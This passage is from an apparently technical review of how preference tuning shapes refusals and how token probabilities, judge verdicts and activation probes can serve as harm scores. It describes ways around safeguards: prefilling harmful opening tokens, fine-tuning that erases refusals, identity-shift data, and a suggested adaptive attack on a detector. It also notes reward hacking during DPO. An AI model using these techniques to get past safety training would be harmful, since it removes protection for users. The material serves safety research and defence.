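Each figure comes from about 1,000 pairs, so differences this small are within sampling error, and training had no detectable effect on the ranking. Without the adjustment for length, all eight figures lie between 46.1% and 46.7%, slightly worse than guessing, probably because preferred replies tend to be longer. Scores were high on only one of the six datasets, where most models exceeded 90%. But GPT-2, which has had no preference training, scored 81.5% on that dataset, so the pairs in it must be easy to rank.

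The cause is in the DPO loss, which for one pair is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the preferred reply's implicit reward minus the rejected reply's. Chen and colleagues prove that if the rejected reply's log-probability under the reference model is higher by $c$, the tuned model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss has fallen to $\log(1+e^{-\beta c})$. In the first outcome above, $c$ is 20 and $\beta$ is 0.1, so the loss has to reach 0.127. It fell from 0.693 to 0.220, which looks like good progress on a training chart, but the order is still wrong. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had switched by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest, after which the model was overfitting.

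Even perfect training can leave a pair in the wrong order. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$, the best possible model satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If 80% of raters prefer the refusal in the example, the last term is 13.9, which is too small to offset the deficit of 20, so ideal training would produce almost exactly the first outcome in the table. If 90% prefer the refusal, the term is 22.0 and the refusal becomes the more probable reply. Real models fall well short of this ideal. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several human votes per pair, Chen and colleagues compared the ranking accuracy of four tuned models with what ideal training would give at a mid-range value of $\beta$. The gaps ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

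These results are weaker evidence about harm than they may appear, because Chen and colleagues used the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, where both replies are attempts to help and may differ only a little. A refusal and a set of working instructions differ much more, so likelihoods may rank them more accurately. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

Ranking accuracy also does not measure how well a model behaves. Early in the training of Pythia 2.8B, it rose along with the share of the model's own replies that a GPT-4 judge preferred to a baseline, but later it kept rising while that share fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the probabilities of the two replies in each training pair too far apart damages the writing ability the model gained in pretraining.

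#### Adding safety to the ratio

A 2026 method changes the target so that safety can outweigh the other terms. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, start with pairs in which raters have chosen the more helpful reply and have separately marked each reply safe or unsafe. They subtract a penalty $C$ from the reward of any unsafe reply. The formula for the best model then gains a term:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}-\frac{C}{\beta}(s_w-s_l)$$

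Here $\alpha$ is the share of raters who find $y_w$ more helpful, and $s$ is 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one. If only 20% of raters find the refusal more helpful than the harmful instructions and $\beta=0.1$, the first two terms sum to −20 − 13.9 = −33.9, and the safety term adds $10C$. The refusal becomes the more likely reply once $C$ exceeds 3.4.

Training then fits the model's ratio of probabilities to this target, which is called density-ratio matching. A very large $C$ makes the calculation unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues get most of its effect by editing the data. If the more helpful reply is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the labels. If both are unsafe, they discard the pair, because an ideal model would give almost no probability to either.

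In tests on Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, the method improved the balance of helpfulness and harmlessness over existing methods. For the Qwen model, a penalty of 30 worked best, and harmlessness dropped at penalties of 40 and above. The main experiments score the replies the models write, so they do not establish how often the tuned models give a safe reply a higher likelihood than an unsafe one. Both models are also small.

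#### How accurate is the implicit reward?

Low ranking accuracy doesn't imply that implicit rewards are inaccurate. The first outcome in the earlier table fails on ranking accuracy but succeeds on implicit reward. Chen and colleagues point out that RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, uses the second measure, reward accuracy. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because a chatbot's replies come from its probabilities, not from the ratio that defines the implicit reward. For evaluating harm, the ratio may be more useful, but the ranking results don't show how well it separates safe from harmful replies.

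High reward accuracy on safety pairs would also support using the reward only to compare replies to the same prompt, where $Z(x)$ cancels. A filter has to separate harmful from harmless replies to thousands of different prompts with one threshold, which reward accuracy doesn't test.

An implicit reward can also rise without a matching improvement in safety. Deng and colleagues trained models with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of reply pairs labelled for safety. After about 1,000 steps, the implicit reward jumped and stayed high, while the loss dropped sharply and became erratic. They interpret this as a sign of reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without improving what the reward is supposed to measure.

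Two guard models also checked what the trained models wrote in response to three sets of risky prompts. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, DPO reduced the average unsafe rate from 28.0% to 25.7% for Llama 2 7B and from 22.4% to 10.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but raised it slightly for Llama 2 13B, from 25.0% to 25.7%. The same training procedure therefore had very different effects on the models' behaviour, which someone looking only at the rewards for the training pairs could miss.

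### Likelihood displacement

The second outcome in the worked example, in which both replies become less likely, is common in DPO training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred replies lose probability even though the loss is falling. This is harmless if the probability goes to other good replies, but they call it catastrophic if it goes to replies with the opposite meaning.

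DPO can lower the probability of the very reply it trains a model to prefer, even in a very simple setting. In one experiment, models were asked whether they agreed with a statement and trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No", "Never" and "Maybe" became more likely.

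A small example shows how this can happen. The model computes each token's logit by multiplying its final activation vector by the token's own vector. Suppose these vectors have only two numbers, where the first is positive for words of agreement and the second measures emphasis. Suppose also that "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−1.2, 1). To raise "No" relative to "Never", training moves the activation in the direction of their difference, (0.2, −1). One step in that direction changes the logit of "Never" by −1.24, that of "No" by −0.2 and that of "Yes" by +0.2. "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both.

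The cause is that "No" and "Never" are so similar. Their shared meaning largely cancels in the subtraction, and what remains has little to do with refusing or disagreeing. (Training also changes the token vectors, which this example leaves out.) For replies of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that predicts which training pairs will cause displacement:

$$\text{CHES}=\left\langle \sum_{k} h^{+}_{k},\; \sum_{k'} h^{-}_{k'}\right\rangle-\left\lVert \sum_{k} h^{+}_{k}\right\rVert^2$$

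Here $h^{+}_{k}$ and $h^{-}_{k'}$ are the activations from which the model predicts each token of the preferred and the rejected reply. The first term grows as the two replies' activations become more alike, and the second subtracts the preferred reply's similarity to itself. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs and found that preferred replies lost more probability in groups with higher scores. Simpler measures, such as the number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other, did not predict the losses.

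Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each harmful prompt in SORRY-Bench, they sampled two replies from each model and used a judge model to label each reply as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above answers and used a reward model to rank two replies of the same kind. They then used DPO to train each model on the pairs of its own replies.

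Refusals on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts. In more than 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals, so the training was similar to teaching a model to prefer "No" to "Never". Some of the probability taken from one wording of a refusal went to replies that complied with the request.

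Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity, after correcting for length, raised the refusal rate instead. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals fell when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred reply, prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did. A different set of replies, written by a range of models and labelled by people, caused no displacement. DPO therefore does not always make models less safe. The failure came from pairs whose two replies were too similar, which are likely to be common when developers sample both replies from a model that already refuses most of the time.

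Displacement affects both likelihood and implicit reward when they are used as harm scores. In the second outcome of the worked example, both measures rank the new harmful reply above the refusal. Checking the training pairs would not reveal the problem, because the implicit reward ranks those correctly. Finding it requires testing replies from outside the training set, including ones generated by the tuned model.

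Nguyen and colleagues' data editing removes only some of these pairs, discarding those with two unsafe replies but keeping those with two safe ones. Pairs of refusals would therefore stay in the training data, although Razin and colleagues found that such pairs lower refusal rates even when a model trains only on them.

### Most of the change is in the first few tokens

The likelihood of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it matters which tokens safety training affects. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-tuned versions. They used a version of GPT-3.5 with its safeguards removed to write harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. The KL divergence between the base and safety-tuned models' next-token distributions was much higher over the first few tokens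 of these answers than over later ones.

Tuned models begin most refusals with the same few phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". These openings make harmful replies much less likely even in a model without safety training. When Qi and colleagues forced the Llama base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned from pretraining that text starting with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions.

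Conversely, when Qi and colleagues started the tuned models' replies with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the attack's success rate rose from near zero to more than 50% as they supplied more tokens. After the opening, the tuned models continued much as the base models would.

This makes the likelihood of a harmful reply a poor guide to its content. Suppose a base model gives each token of a harmful reply an average log-probability of −1, and safety training lowers the total for the first five tokens by 25. The reply's perplexity rises from 2.7 to 9.5 if it has 20 tokens, but only to 3.1 if it has 200, although the longer reply probably contains more harmful detail. If the opening is left out of the score, the change almost disappears. Scoring only the opening reduces the effect of length, but the score then measures whether the model would refuse the prompt.

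KL divergence compares whole distributions, so it can be high because the tuned model favours "I" over "Unfortunately" as an opening. A large divergence shows where training changed the model, but finding out how much less likely the harmful text became requires checking the probabilities of the harmful tokens.

#### Why the later tokens change less

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People who write example refusals begin with the refusal and have no reason to write part of a harmful answer first. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

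Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, propose a different cause. They argue that the gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust the model's weights, weakens over the course of a reply, so safety training begins to change the later tokens but does not finish. For Llama 3.1 8B, they found a KL divergence between the tuned and base models of about 1.8 at the start of a reply and about 0.5 later. This confirms the pattern in a newer model, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict it.

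An experiment by Qi and colleagues favours the first explanation. They added training examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The tuned model then differed more from its base model at later tokens, and it often resisted attacks better. If changing the data is enough to make training affect later tokens more, weak gradients cannot be the whole cause.

Bach and colleagues also counted "base-favored tokens", those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the tuned model does, and treated them as a sign of incomplete training. They found about 45 at the start of replies in harmful contexts and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless ones. These counts are hard to interpret because each model's probabilities add up to 1. If training makes some tokens more likely, it must make others less likely, so base-favored tokens appear wherever the models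 differ. The count was also highest at the start of replies, where training had changed the probabilities most. Some of the differences may come from the change of version, since this analysis compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a tuned Llama 3 model.

Their test of what these tokens do is more convincing. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote each reply, they penalized the base-favored tokens in proportion to the difference between the two models' logits. This cut the success rate of attacks that supplied the first four tokens of a harmful reply from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on general benchmarks mostly changed by a percentage point or two. The difference between the tuned and base models is small after the opening, but it still contains some information about safety, and amplifying it can change what the model writes. This is encouraging for scores based on the ratio of the two models' probabilities,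 which use the same difference.

#### Which tokens safety training favours

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked for the tokens whose probability rises most with safety training. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions, subtracted the base model's probability for each vocabulary token from the tuned model's, and averaged the differences over all positions. The ten tokens with the largest gains included "I", "'m", "cannot", "can", "but", "assistant" and a comma, which are parts of a polite refusal. A rise in their probability is evidence that the model is about to refuse, but the tokens themselves are neither harmful nor harmless.

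Wang and colleagues then changed the logits of the top 50 tokens while Qwen2.5-7B replied to harmful prompts.

| Change to the logits | 50 safety tokens | 50 random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raised by 5 | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Blocked completely | 41.5% | 34.0% |

The percentages are the share of harmful prompts on which the attack succeeded. Raising the safety tokens nearly eliminated harmful replies. However, adding 5 to a logit multiplies a token's odds against the unaltered tokens by about 148, which may have nearly forced the model to write something that resembled a refusal. Blocking the tokens had a much smaller effect, which suggests that the model could refuse in other words or avoid harmful content in other ways. The random tokens are also a weak control, because most tokens in a vocabulary are rare. Changing 50 words as common as the safety tokens would have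 been a fairer comparison.

The probabilities of safety tokens were more useful for tracking a single model over time. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems mixed with harmful examples. During training, the average probability of the safety tokens on harmful prompts fell, and so did the share of safe replies. The researchers then developed a fine-tuning method that keeps these probabilities close to their original values. It reduced the harm from such fine-tuning and was about as accurate on the intended task as ordinary fine-tuning. This supports a causal link between the probabilities and refusal, at least when someone fine-tunes a model on a new task.

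### What the likelihood of a reply measures after tuning

Rearranging the formula for the implicit reward shows what goes into a tuned model's likelihood:

$$\log\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

The first term is how predictable the reply was before preference training, so tuning doesn't remove the effects of length and wording. Only the second term contains the reward, which depends on harm but also on helpfulness, tone and whatever else the raters liked. The third depends on the prompt.

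A text's likelihood is the probability that a particular model will write exactly that text, and fine-tuning can change it without changing how harmful the text is. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. After six updates to the weights, the share of harmful instructions that the model followed had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Before fine-tuning, the loss on the harmful answers, which is their average negative log-probability, was unusually high for the first few tokens, and the probabilities of those tokens changed most.

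Comparing replies to the same prompt by their implicit rewards removes the first and third terms, but it requires the right reference model. Many developers release only the finished chatbot and its base model. The ratio of their probabilities reflects all the training in between, including training on formatting and style. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens favored by the base model were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Olmo 3's intermediate versions are public, so anyone can compute the implicit reward for the DPO stage alone and check it against human labels of harm.

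## Can the next-token distribution serve as a harm score?

Safety fine-tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so a harm score can ignore the rest. An engineer can run the model on a prompt and read the probabilities of the possible first tokens without generating a reply. If "Sorry" and "Cannot" are more likely than usual, the prompt is probably a kind the model learned to refuse. When the model is used as a judge, the equivalent score is the probability of a verdict token, such as "yes" when asked whether a text is harmful.

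Both methods use a single next-token distribution, so length and wording affect them much less than they affect the likelihood of a whole text. But they measure different things, because the first-token score depends on what the model learned to refuse, while the judge's score depends on the question the judge is asked. The first-token score also applies only to prompts, since no reply exists yet, whereas the judge can score either a prompt or a reply.

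### The first token of a reply

Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, first tried to detect toxic prompts by how often a model refuses them. They took 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with a chatbot, had Llama 2 answer each prompt up to 100 times, and counted the replies that opened with a refusal phrase. With the best threshold, this count classified about 80% of the prompts correctly. But with ten replies per prompt, no threshold could catch any toxic prompts while keeping the false positive rate within 10%. Llama 2 must therefore have refused at least ten of the 100 benign prompts all ten times.

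Sampling that many replies is also too slow for a live system. The logit of one opening word was about as accurate, at 81.0% for "Sorry", 78.5% for "I" and 75.5% for "Cannot", and takes only one forward pass. It also has no sampling error, so it can rank two prompts even when the model would refuse both ten times out of ten.

Their full method, MULI (Moderation Using LLM Introspection), uses every token in the vocabulary:

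1. Run the model on the prompt and take the logits at the position where the reply would begin.
2. Turn them into probabilities $p_i$ with the softmax function, and turn each probability into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$.
3. Subtract each token's average log-odds $\mu_i$ over the training prompts and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$.
4. Multiply each result by a learned weight $w_i$, add them up with a constant $b$, and flag the prompt if the total is above a threshold.

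$$s(x)=b+\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The weights come from logistic regression on labelled prompts, with a penalty proportional to $\sum_i |w_i|$. This penalty, called the lasso, drives most weights to nearly zero, so the score depends on relatively few tokens.

The logarithm in step 2 is essential. Suppose the probability of "Cannot" is 0.00001 for one prompt and 0.001 for another. The two probabilities differ by less than 0.001, but the log-odds are −11.5 and −6.9. When Hu and colleagues used plain probabilities instead, the share of toxic prompts that MULI caught at a false positive rate of 1% fell from 81.2% to 1.1%.

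The tests of MULI used three datasets, with Llama 2 7B as the model. The table shows the share of toxic prompts that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Llama Guard is an early guard model from Meta, and the Moderation API is OpenAI's classification service.

| Detector | ToxicChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | OpenAI's moderation dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MULI trained on ToxicChat | 42.5% | 31.3% | 24.9% |
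| MULI trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M | 33.4% | 66.9% | 25.9% |
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 6.1% | 63.7% | 15.1% |

MULI had an advantage on the dataset that supplied its training prompts, because it had learned that dataset's definition of toxicity. Results on other datasets are a fairer comparison. MULI still beat Llama Guard on all of them, but on LMSYS-Chat-1M the Moderation API caught twice as many toxic prompts as the version of MULI trained on ToxicChat.

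If one prompt in a thousand is toxic, MULI's ToxicChat results imply about 100 false alarms for every 43 toxic prompts caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and about 1,000 for every 81 at a 1% rate. But a rate as low as 0.1% is hard to measure. The ToxicChat test set has 4,721 benign prompts, so 0.1% means four false alarms, and a few wrong labels could move the threshold a lot. At that rate, MULI caught 32.9% of toxic prompts after training on 100 examples, 27.9% after 1,000 and 42.5% after all 5,082, which suggests a lot of noise. At a 1% rate, the results improved steadily with more training data, and MULI's lead on ToxicChat was still large (81.2%, against 49.7% for Llama Guard and 39.0% for the Moderation API).

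Hu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the ToxicChat prompts and asked whether each was toxic. At a false positive rate of 1.4%, GPT-4o caught 71.8% of the toxic prompts and MULI caught 86.7%. The instructions to GPT-4o didn't define "toxic", so it had to classify the prompts without the annotators' criteria.

### How much of the score is refusal?

If MULI works by detecting a suppressed refusal, it should work better on models that refuse more reliably. Hu and colleagues report a clear correlation between MULI's performance on a model and how well that model resists human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. At a false positive rate of 0.1% on ToxicChat, MULI caught 46.1% of toxic prompts with Llama 2 13B, 28.7% with Llama 3 8B and 9.4% with GPT-2.

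GPT-2 has had no safety training, yet at a false positive rate of 1%, MULI on GPT-2 caught 40.9% of toxic prompts, slightly more than the Moderation API. Some of the signal must therefore come from something other than refusal. A model's next-token prediction depends on the prompt's topic and style, and a classifier with tens of thousands of inputs can learn which topics tend to be toxic. Hu and colleagues also tried a logistic regression on the logits instead of the log-odds, and it performed about as well. That version is mathematically a linear probe on the last layer's activations.

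The learned weights also suggest a mixture. In the version trained on all the ToxicChat data, "Unable" and "Cannot" were in the top 1% of tokens by weight, as one would expect of a refusal detector. But "Sorry" was 80% of the way down the ranking, where the weights are close to zero. Lasso often gives redundant features little weight, so another refusal word may have made "Sorry" redundant. Still, the weights don't prove that the classifier relies mainly on refusal.

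To the extent that the next-token distribution works as a harm score, it inherits the model's mistakes. The benign ToxicChat prompts with the highest MULI scores included a request for flirtatious lines and "Tell me something risque", which a cautious model might well refuse. One of the toxic prompts with the lowest scores was a request for "Walter whites recipe", a reference to the methamphetamine cook in the series *Breaking Bad*. Others were very long prompts with little toxic content. The score therefore produces false positives when the model refuses too readily and false negatives when it fails to recognise a harmful prompt. Adding a first-token score to such a model may catch harmful prompts that it would otherwise have answered, but is unlikely to correct its errors about what counts as harmful.

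#### "I" minus "Sure"

The filter in *GradShield* uses a simpler score, which needs no training:

$$S(x)=z_{\text{I}}(x)-z_{\text{Sure}}(x)$$

Here $z$ is the logit of each word as the first token of the reply. "I" usually begins "I cannot", and "Sure" usually begins an answer. The score would be a poor way to compare arbitrary prompts, because "I" is also a natural first word for a harmless reply about the assistant itself. The filter avoids this problem by always using a prompt known to be harmful. A fall in the score then means the model has become less likely to refuse, so the score evaluates the model, not the prompt.

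The filter is meant to protect a chatbot when customers fine-tune it on their own data. It calculates how a small update on each training example would change $S$, then removes the examples that would lower $S$ most. This calculation requires a score with a gradient, which a written reply marked as safe or harmful doesn't have.

The score follows refusal closely. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B began every reply to a set of harmful prompts with "I", and Qwen 2.5 7B began about 85% of its replies that way. As the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful examples, "Sure" replaced "I" as the most likely first token, after 10 to 15 updates for the two newer models and 20 to 25 for Llama 2. The score began to fall as the attack success rate began to rise, though the paper shows this only in graphs and gives no correlation coefficient. The attack success rate counts every reply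 without a refusal phrase as a success, so both measures track refusal and would agree even if the replies were harmless nonsense.

The filter's results are stronger evidence. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones raised the average harmfulness of its replies from 1.16 to 4.96, as rated by GPT-4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. With the filter, the average was 1.04. The score also helped with training data that looks harmless. A set of "identity-shift" examples, which weaken refusals without containing obviously harmful text, raised the attack success rate to 75%. Removing the examples that Llama Guard flagged lowered it to 53%, and filtering with GradShield lowered it to 1%. The filter also worked when the harmful answers began with "I can help with this", an opening an attacker might use in the hope that the shared "I" would hide them.

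All of this depends on starting with a model that refuses harmful requests. In another experiment, the researchers computed the scores with a model they had fine-tuned on harmful data. The filter no longer separated harmful examples from benign ones, and new models trained on the data it kept became highly harmful.

A base model would be an equally poor choice, and some newer chatbots may be too. A model that answers a dubious request with harmless generalities, as OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do, may begin its reply the same way as any other. A reasoning model often writes out its deliberation first, so its first token comes long before the decision to refuse. Hu and colleagues did not test MULI against attackers who adapt to it. An obvious attack would be to ask the model to start with a particular word, such as "Title:", which would make every refusal word less likely.

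### Entropy instead of particular words

Other scores ignore which words are likely and measure how uncertain the model is. The usual measure is entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and about 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) computed entropy after each token of a prompt, at eight of the model's layers. They got a next-token distribution from a middle layer by multiplying its activations by the matrix that normally produces logits at the last layer. They acknowledge that this technique, the logit lens, gives only a distorted view of the model's predictions.

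Their most accurate score on two of three models was the share of steps at which entropy moved in one direction. If the entropies over a five-token prompt are 3.1, 2.8, 2.9, 2.2 and 1.9, entropy falls at three of the four steps, so the score is 0.75. A higher share of falls indicated a harmful prompt for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, while a higher share of rises did so for Gemma 7B.

At a layer about two thirds of the way through each model, this score separated harmful requests from ordinary ones with an average AUROC of 0.94 for Llama and Qwen and 0.76 for Gemma. The average entropy of a prompt separated them much less consistently. On one pair of datasets, its AUROC was 0.89 for Qwen but 0.67 for Llama and 0.62 for Gemma.

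The result did not hold when Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the ordinary requests with benign prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The average AUROC fell to 0.35 for Llama and Qwen and 0.44 for Gemma, so the benign prompts tended to score as more harmful than the harmful ones. They conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is constructed rather than the request it contains.

Length is probably part of that construction. A model is often very uncertain over the first few words and less so once it has context, so entropy may fall at a larger share of steps in a short prompt. If the harmful requests were shorter than the ordinary ones, a word count might have worked as well. Nikolenko and colleagues mention prompt length as an influence on entropy and leave the comparison for future work. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions, so refusal training cannot explain the result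 for those two.

### The verdict token of a judge

A judge's instructions specify what it should evaluate, so its next-token distribution is easier to interpret. If the instructions ask for "yes" or "no", the score is simply

$$S_{\text{yes}}=P(\text{yes}\mid\text{instructions and text})$$

For a rating $r$ from 1 to 5, the probability-weighted rating is

$$S_{\text{weighted}}=\sum_{r=1}^{5} r\cdot P(r\mid\text{instructions and text})$$

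Suppose a judge rates how harmful two replies are, where 5 is the most harmful, and its next-token distributions are as follows.

| Reply | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely rating | Weighted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.65 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2 | 3.15 |

A judge that always writes its most likely rating gives both replies a 2. The weighted rating shows that B is much more worrying, but it can also hide information, because a reply with all its probability on 3 gets the same score as one split evenly between 1 and 5. For a safety filter, the probability of a rating of 4 or 5 may be more useful. That probability is 0 for A and 0.40 for B.

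Judge models often give two replies the same written rating. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judge models rate each reply in a pair separately, from 1 to 5, then checked whether the reply that GPT-4 preferred got the higher rating. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, it did in 50.1% of pairs, but the ratings tied in another 42.5%. Written ratings also varied between runs. When they sampled ten ratings for each reply, even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time.

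They then compared written ratings from 1 to 10 with the two probability scores. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks of reply pairs and seven benchmarks of individual ratings. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply scored higher, with ties between written ratings broken at random. Selene-1 is a Llama model fine-tuned for judging.

| Judge | Accuracy: written | Accuracy: "yes" | Accuracy: weighted | Correlation: written | Correlation: "yes" | Correlation: weighted |
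|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

For three of the four judges, the weighted rating was best at choosing between two replies and about as good as the written rating at matching the reference ratings. Probabilities of "yes" were mostly close to 0 or 1, so they correlated less well with a five-point scale. This weaker correlation matters less for a filter, which only has to score harmful replies higher than harmless ones.

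The weighted rating failed badly for Qwen3 14B. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated logits, but the tokenizer may have contributed. Qwen tokenizers split numbers into single digits, so a rating of 10 begins with the same token as a rating of 1, and an excellent reply could get a very low score. A scale from 1 to 5 avoids the problem. Prometheus, another model fine-tuned for judging, failed with both probability scores because it didn't follow the new instructions. These failures are a reason to check how much probability a judge assigns to the allowed answers before using those probabilities as a score.

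Most of these benchmarks test general quality, but HHH-Alignment (helpful, honest and harmless) includes harmlessness as one of its topics. On its 221 pairs, the weighted rating was five or six percentage points more accurate than the written one for Phi-4, Llama and Selene-1. This is encouraging, but the difference is only about a dozen pairs for each model.

A second comparison found smaller gains. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) had five models rate the similarity of sentences, the positivity of Yelp reviews and the quality of chatbot replies from 1 to 5. The weighted rating correlated better with human labels than the most likely rating did in 14 of 15 cases, but the average improvement was only about 0.02. On chatbot replies, the task most like judging harm, no model's weighted rating correlated with human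 labels above 0.55.

Their main subject is a different problem, that a judge's answer can change with the format of the question. Gemma 3 12B gave two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity of 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers don't quite contradict each other, since 3 is the middle of the scale, but filters based on the two formats could behave very differently.

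Feldhus and colleagues argue that models form a judgment in a shared set of components and then translate it into the requested format, and that the inconsistency arises in the translation. To test this, they copied activations from those components while a model processed a prompt that deserved a high rating, then inserted them while the model answered a yes-or-no question about a bad example. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this changed the answer to the positive one in at least 99% of cases on four of five tasks. In the other four models it often failed, including in more than 95% of cases on a task with three possible labels. The researchers think this suggests the translation step is fragile, but they accept that the copied activations may depend on the format. Either way, a threshold chosen for one wording of the question may not suit another.

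For harm specifically, the most direct evidence here is the Llama Guard baseline in the tests of MULI. Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe", and Hu and colleagues used the difference between the two logits as its score. This equals the log-odds of "unsafe" against "safe":

$$z_{\text{unsafe}}-z_{\text{safe}}=\log\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})}$$

On ToxicChat, the score caught 90.9% of toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 10%, 49.7% at 1% and 5.3% at 0.1%. The written verdict alone would have given only one trade-off between detection and false positives. Detection fell so steeply because a few benign prompts scored higher than nearly all the toxic ones.

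## How is harmfulness read from a model's activations?

The next-token distribution comes from one token's activations at the last layer, but a probe can use any token's activations at any layer. It can therefore pick up information about harm that has little effect on the next token. A probe can score both prompts and replies, because the model computes activations for both.

### Building a probe

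Building a probe takes four steps:

1. Collect texts that people, or another model, have labelled harmful or harmless.
2. Run the language model on each text and save the activations at a chosen layer and token. The last token is a common choice, because only its activations can reflect the whole text.
3. Find the direction in activation space that best separates the two groups.
4. Choose a threshold, using labelled texts that played no part in step 3.

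Activations usually consist of thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the harmful texts have average activations of (3, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 1). The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from the other, a method called difference of means:

$$w=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}=(3,1)-(1,1)=(2,0)$$

This direction runs along the first axis, so the probe uses only the first number. The threshold is 2, the midpoint between the averages on that axis. The probe flags a text with activations (2.6, 0.3) but does not flag one with (1.4, 2).

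Logistic regression instead adjusts a weight for each number until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. It can use the second number even though its average is the same in both groups. Suppose both numbers are normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both rise with the length of the text. The threshold of 2 then classifies 84% of texts correctly. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first removes much of the variation due to length, and a threshold of 1.2 on the result classifies 95% correctly. With enough data, logistic regression would find roughly this rule. With few texts and thousands of numbers, it can fit accidental patterns, which is a reason to prefer difference of means for small datasets.

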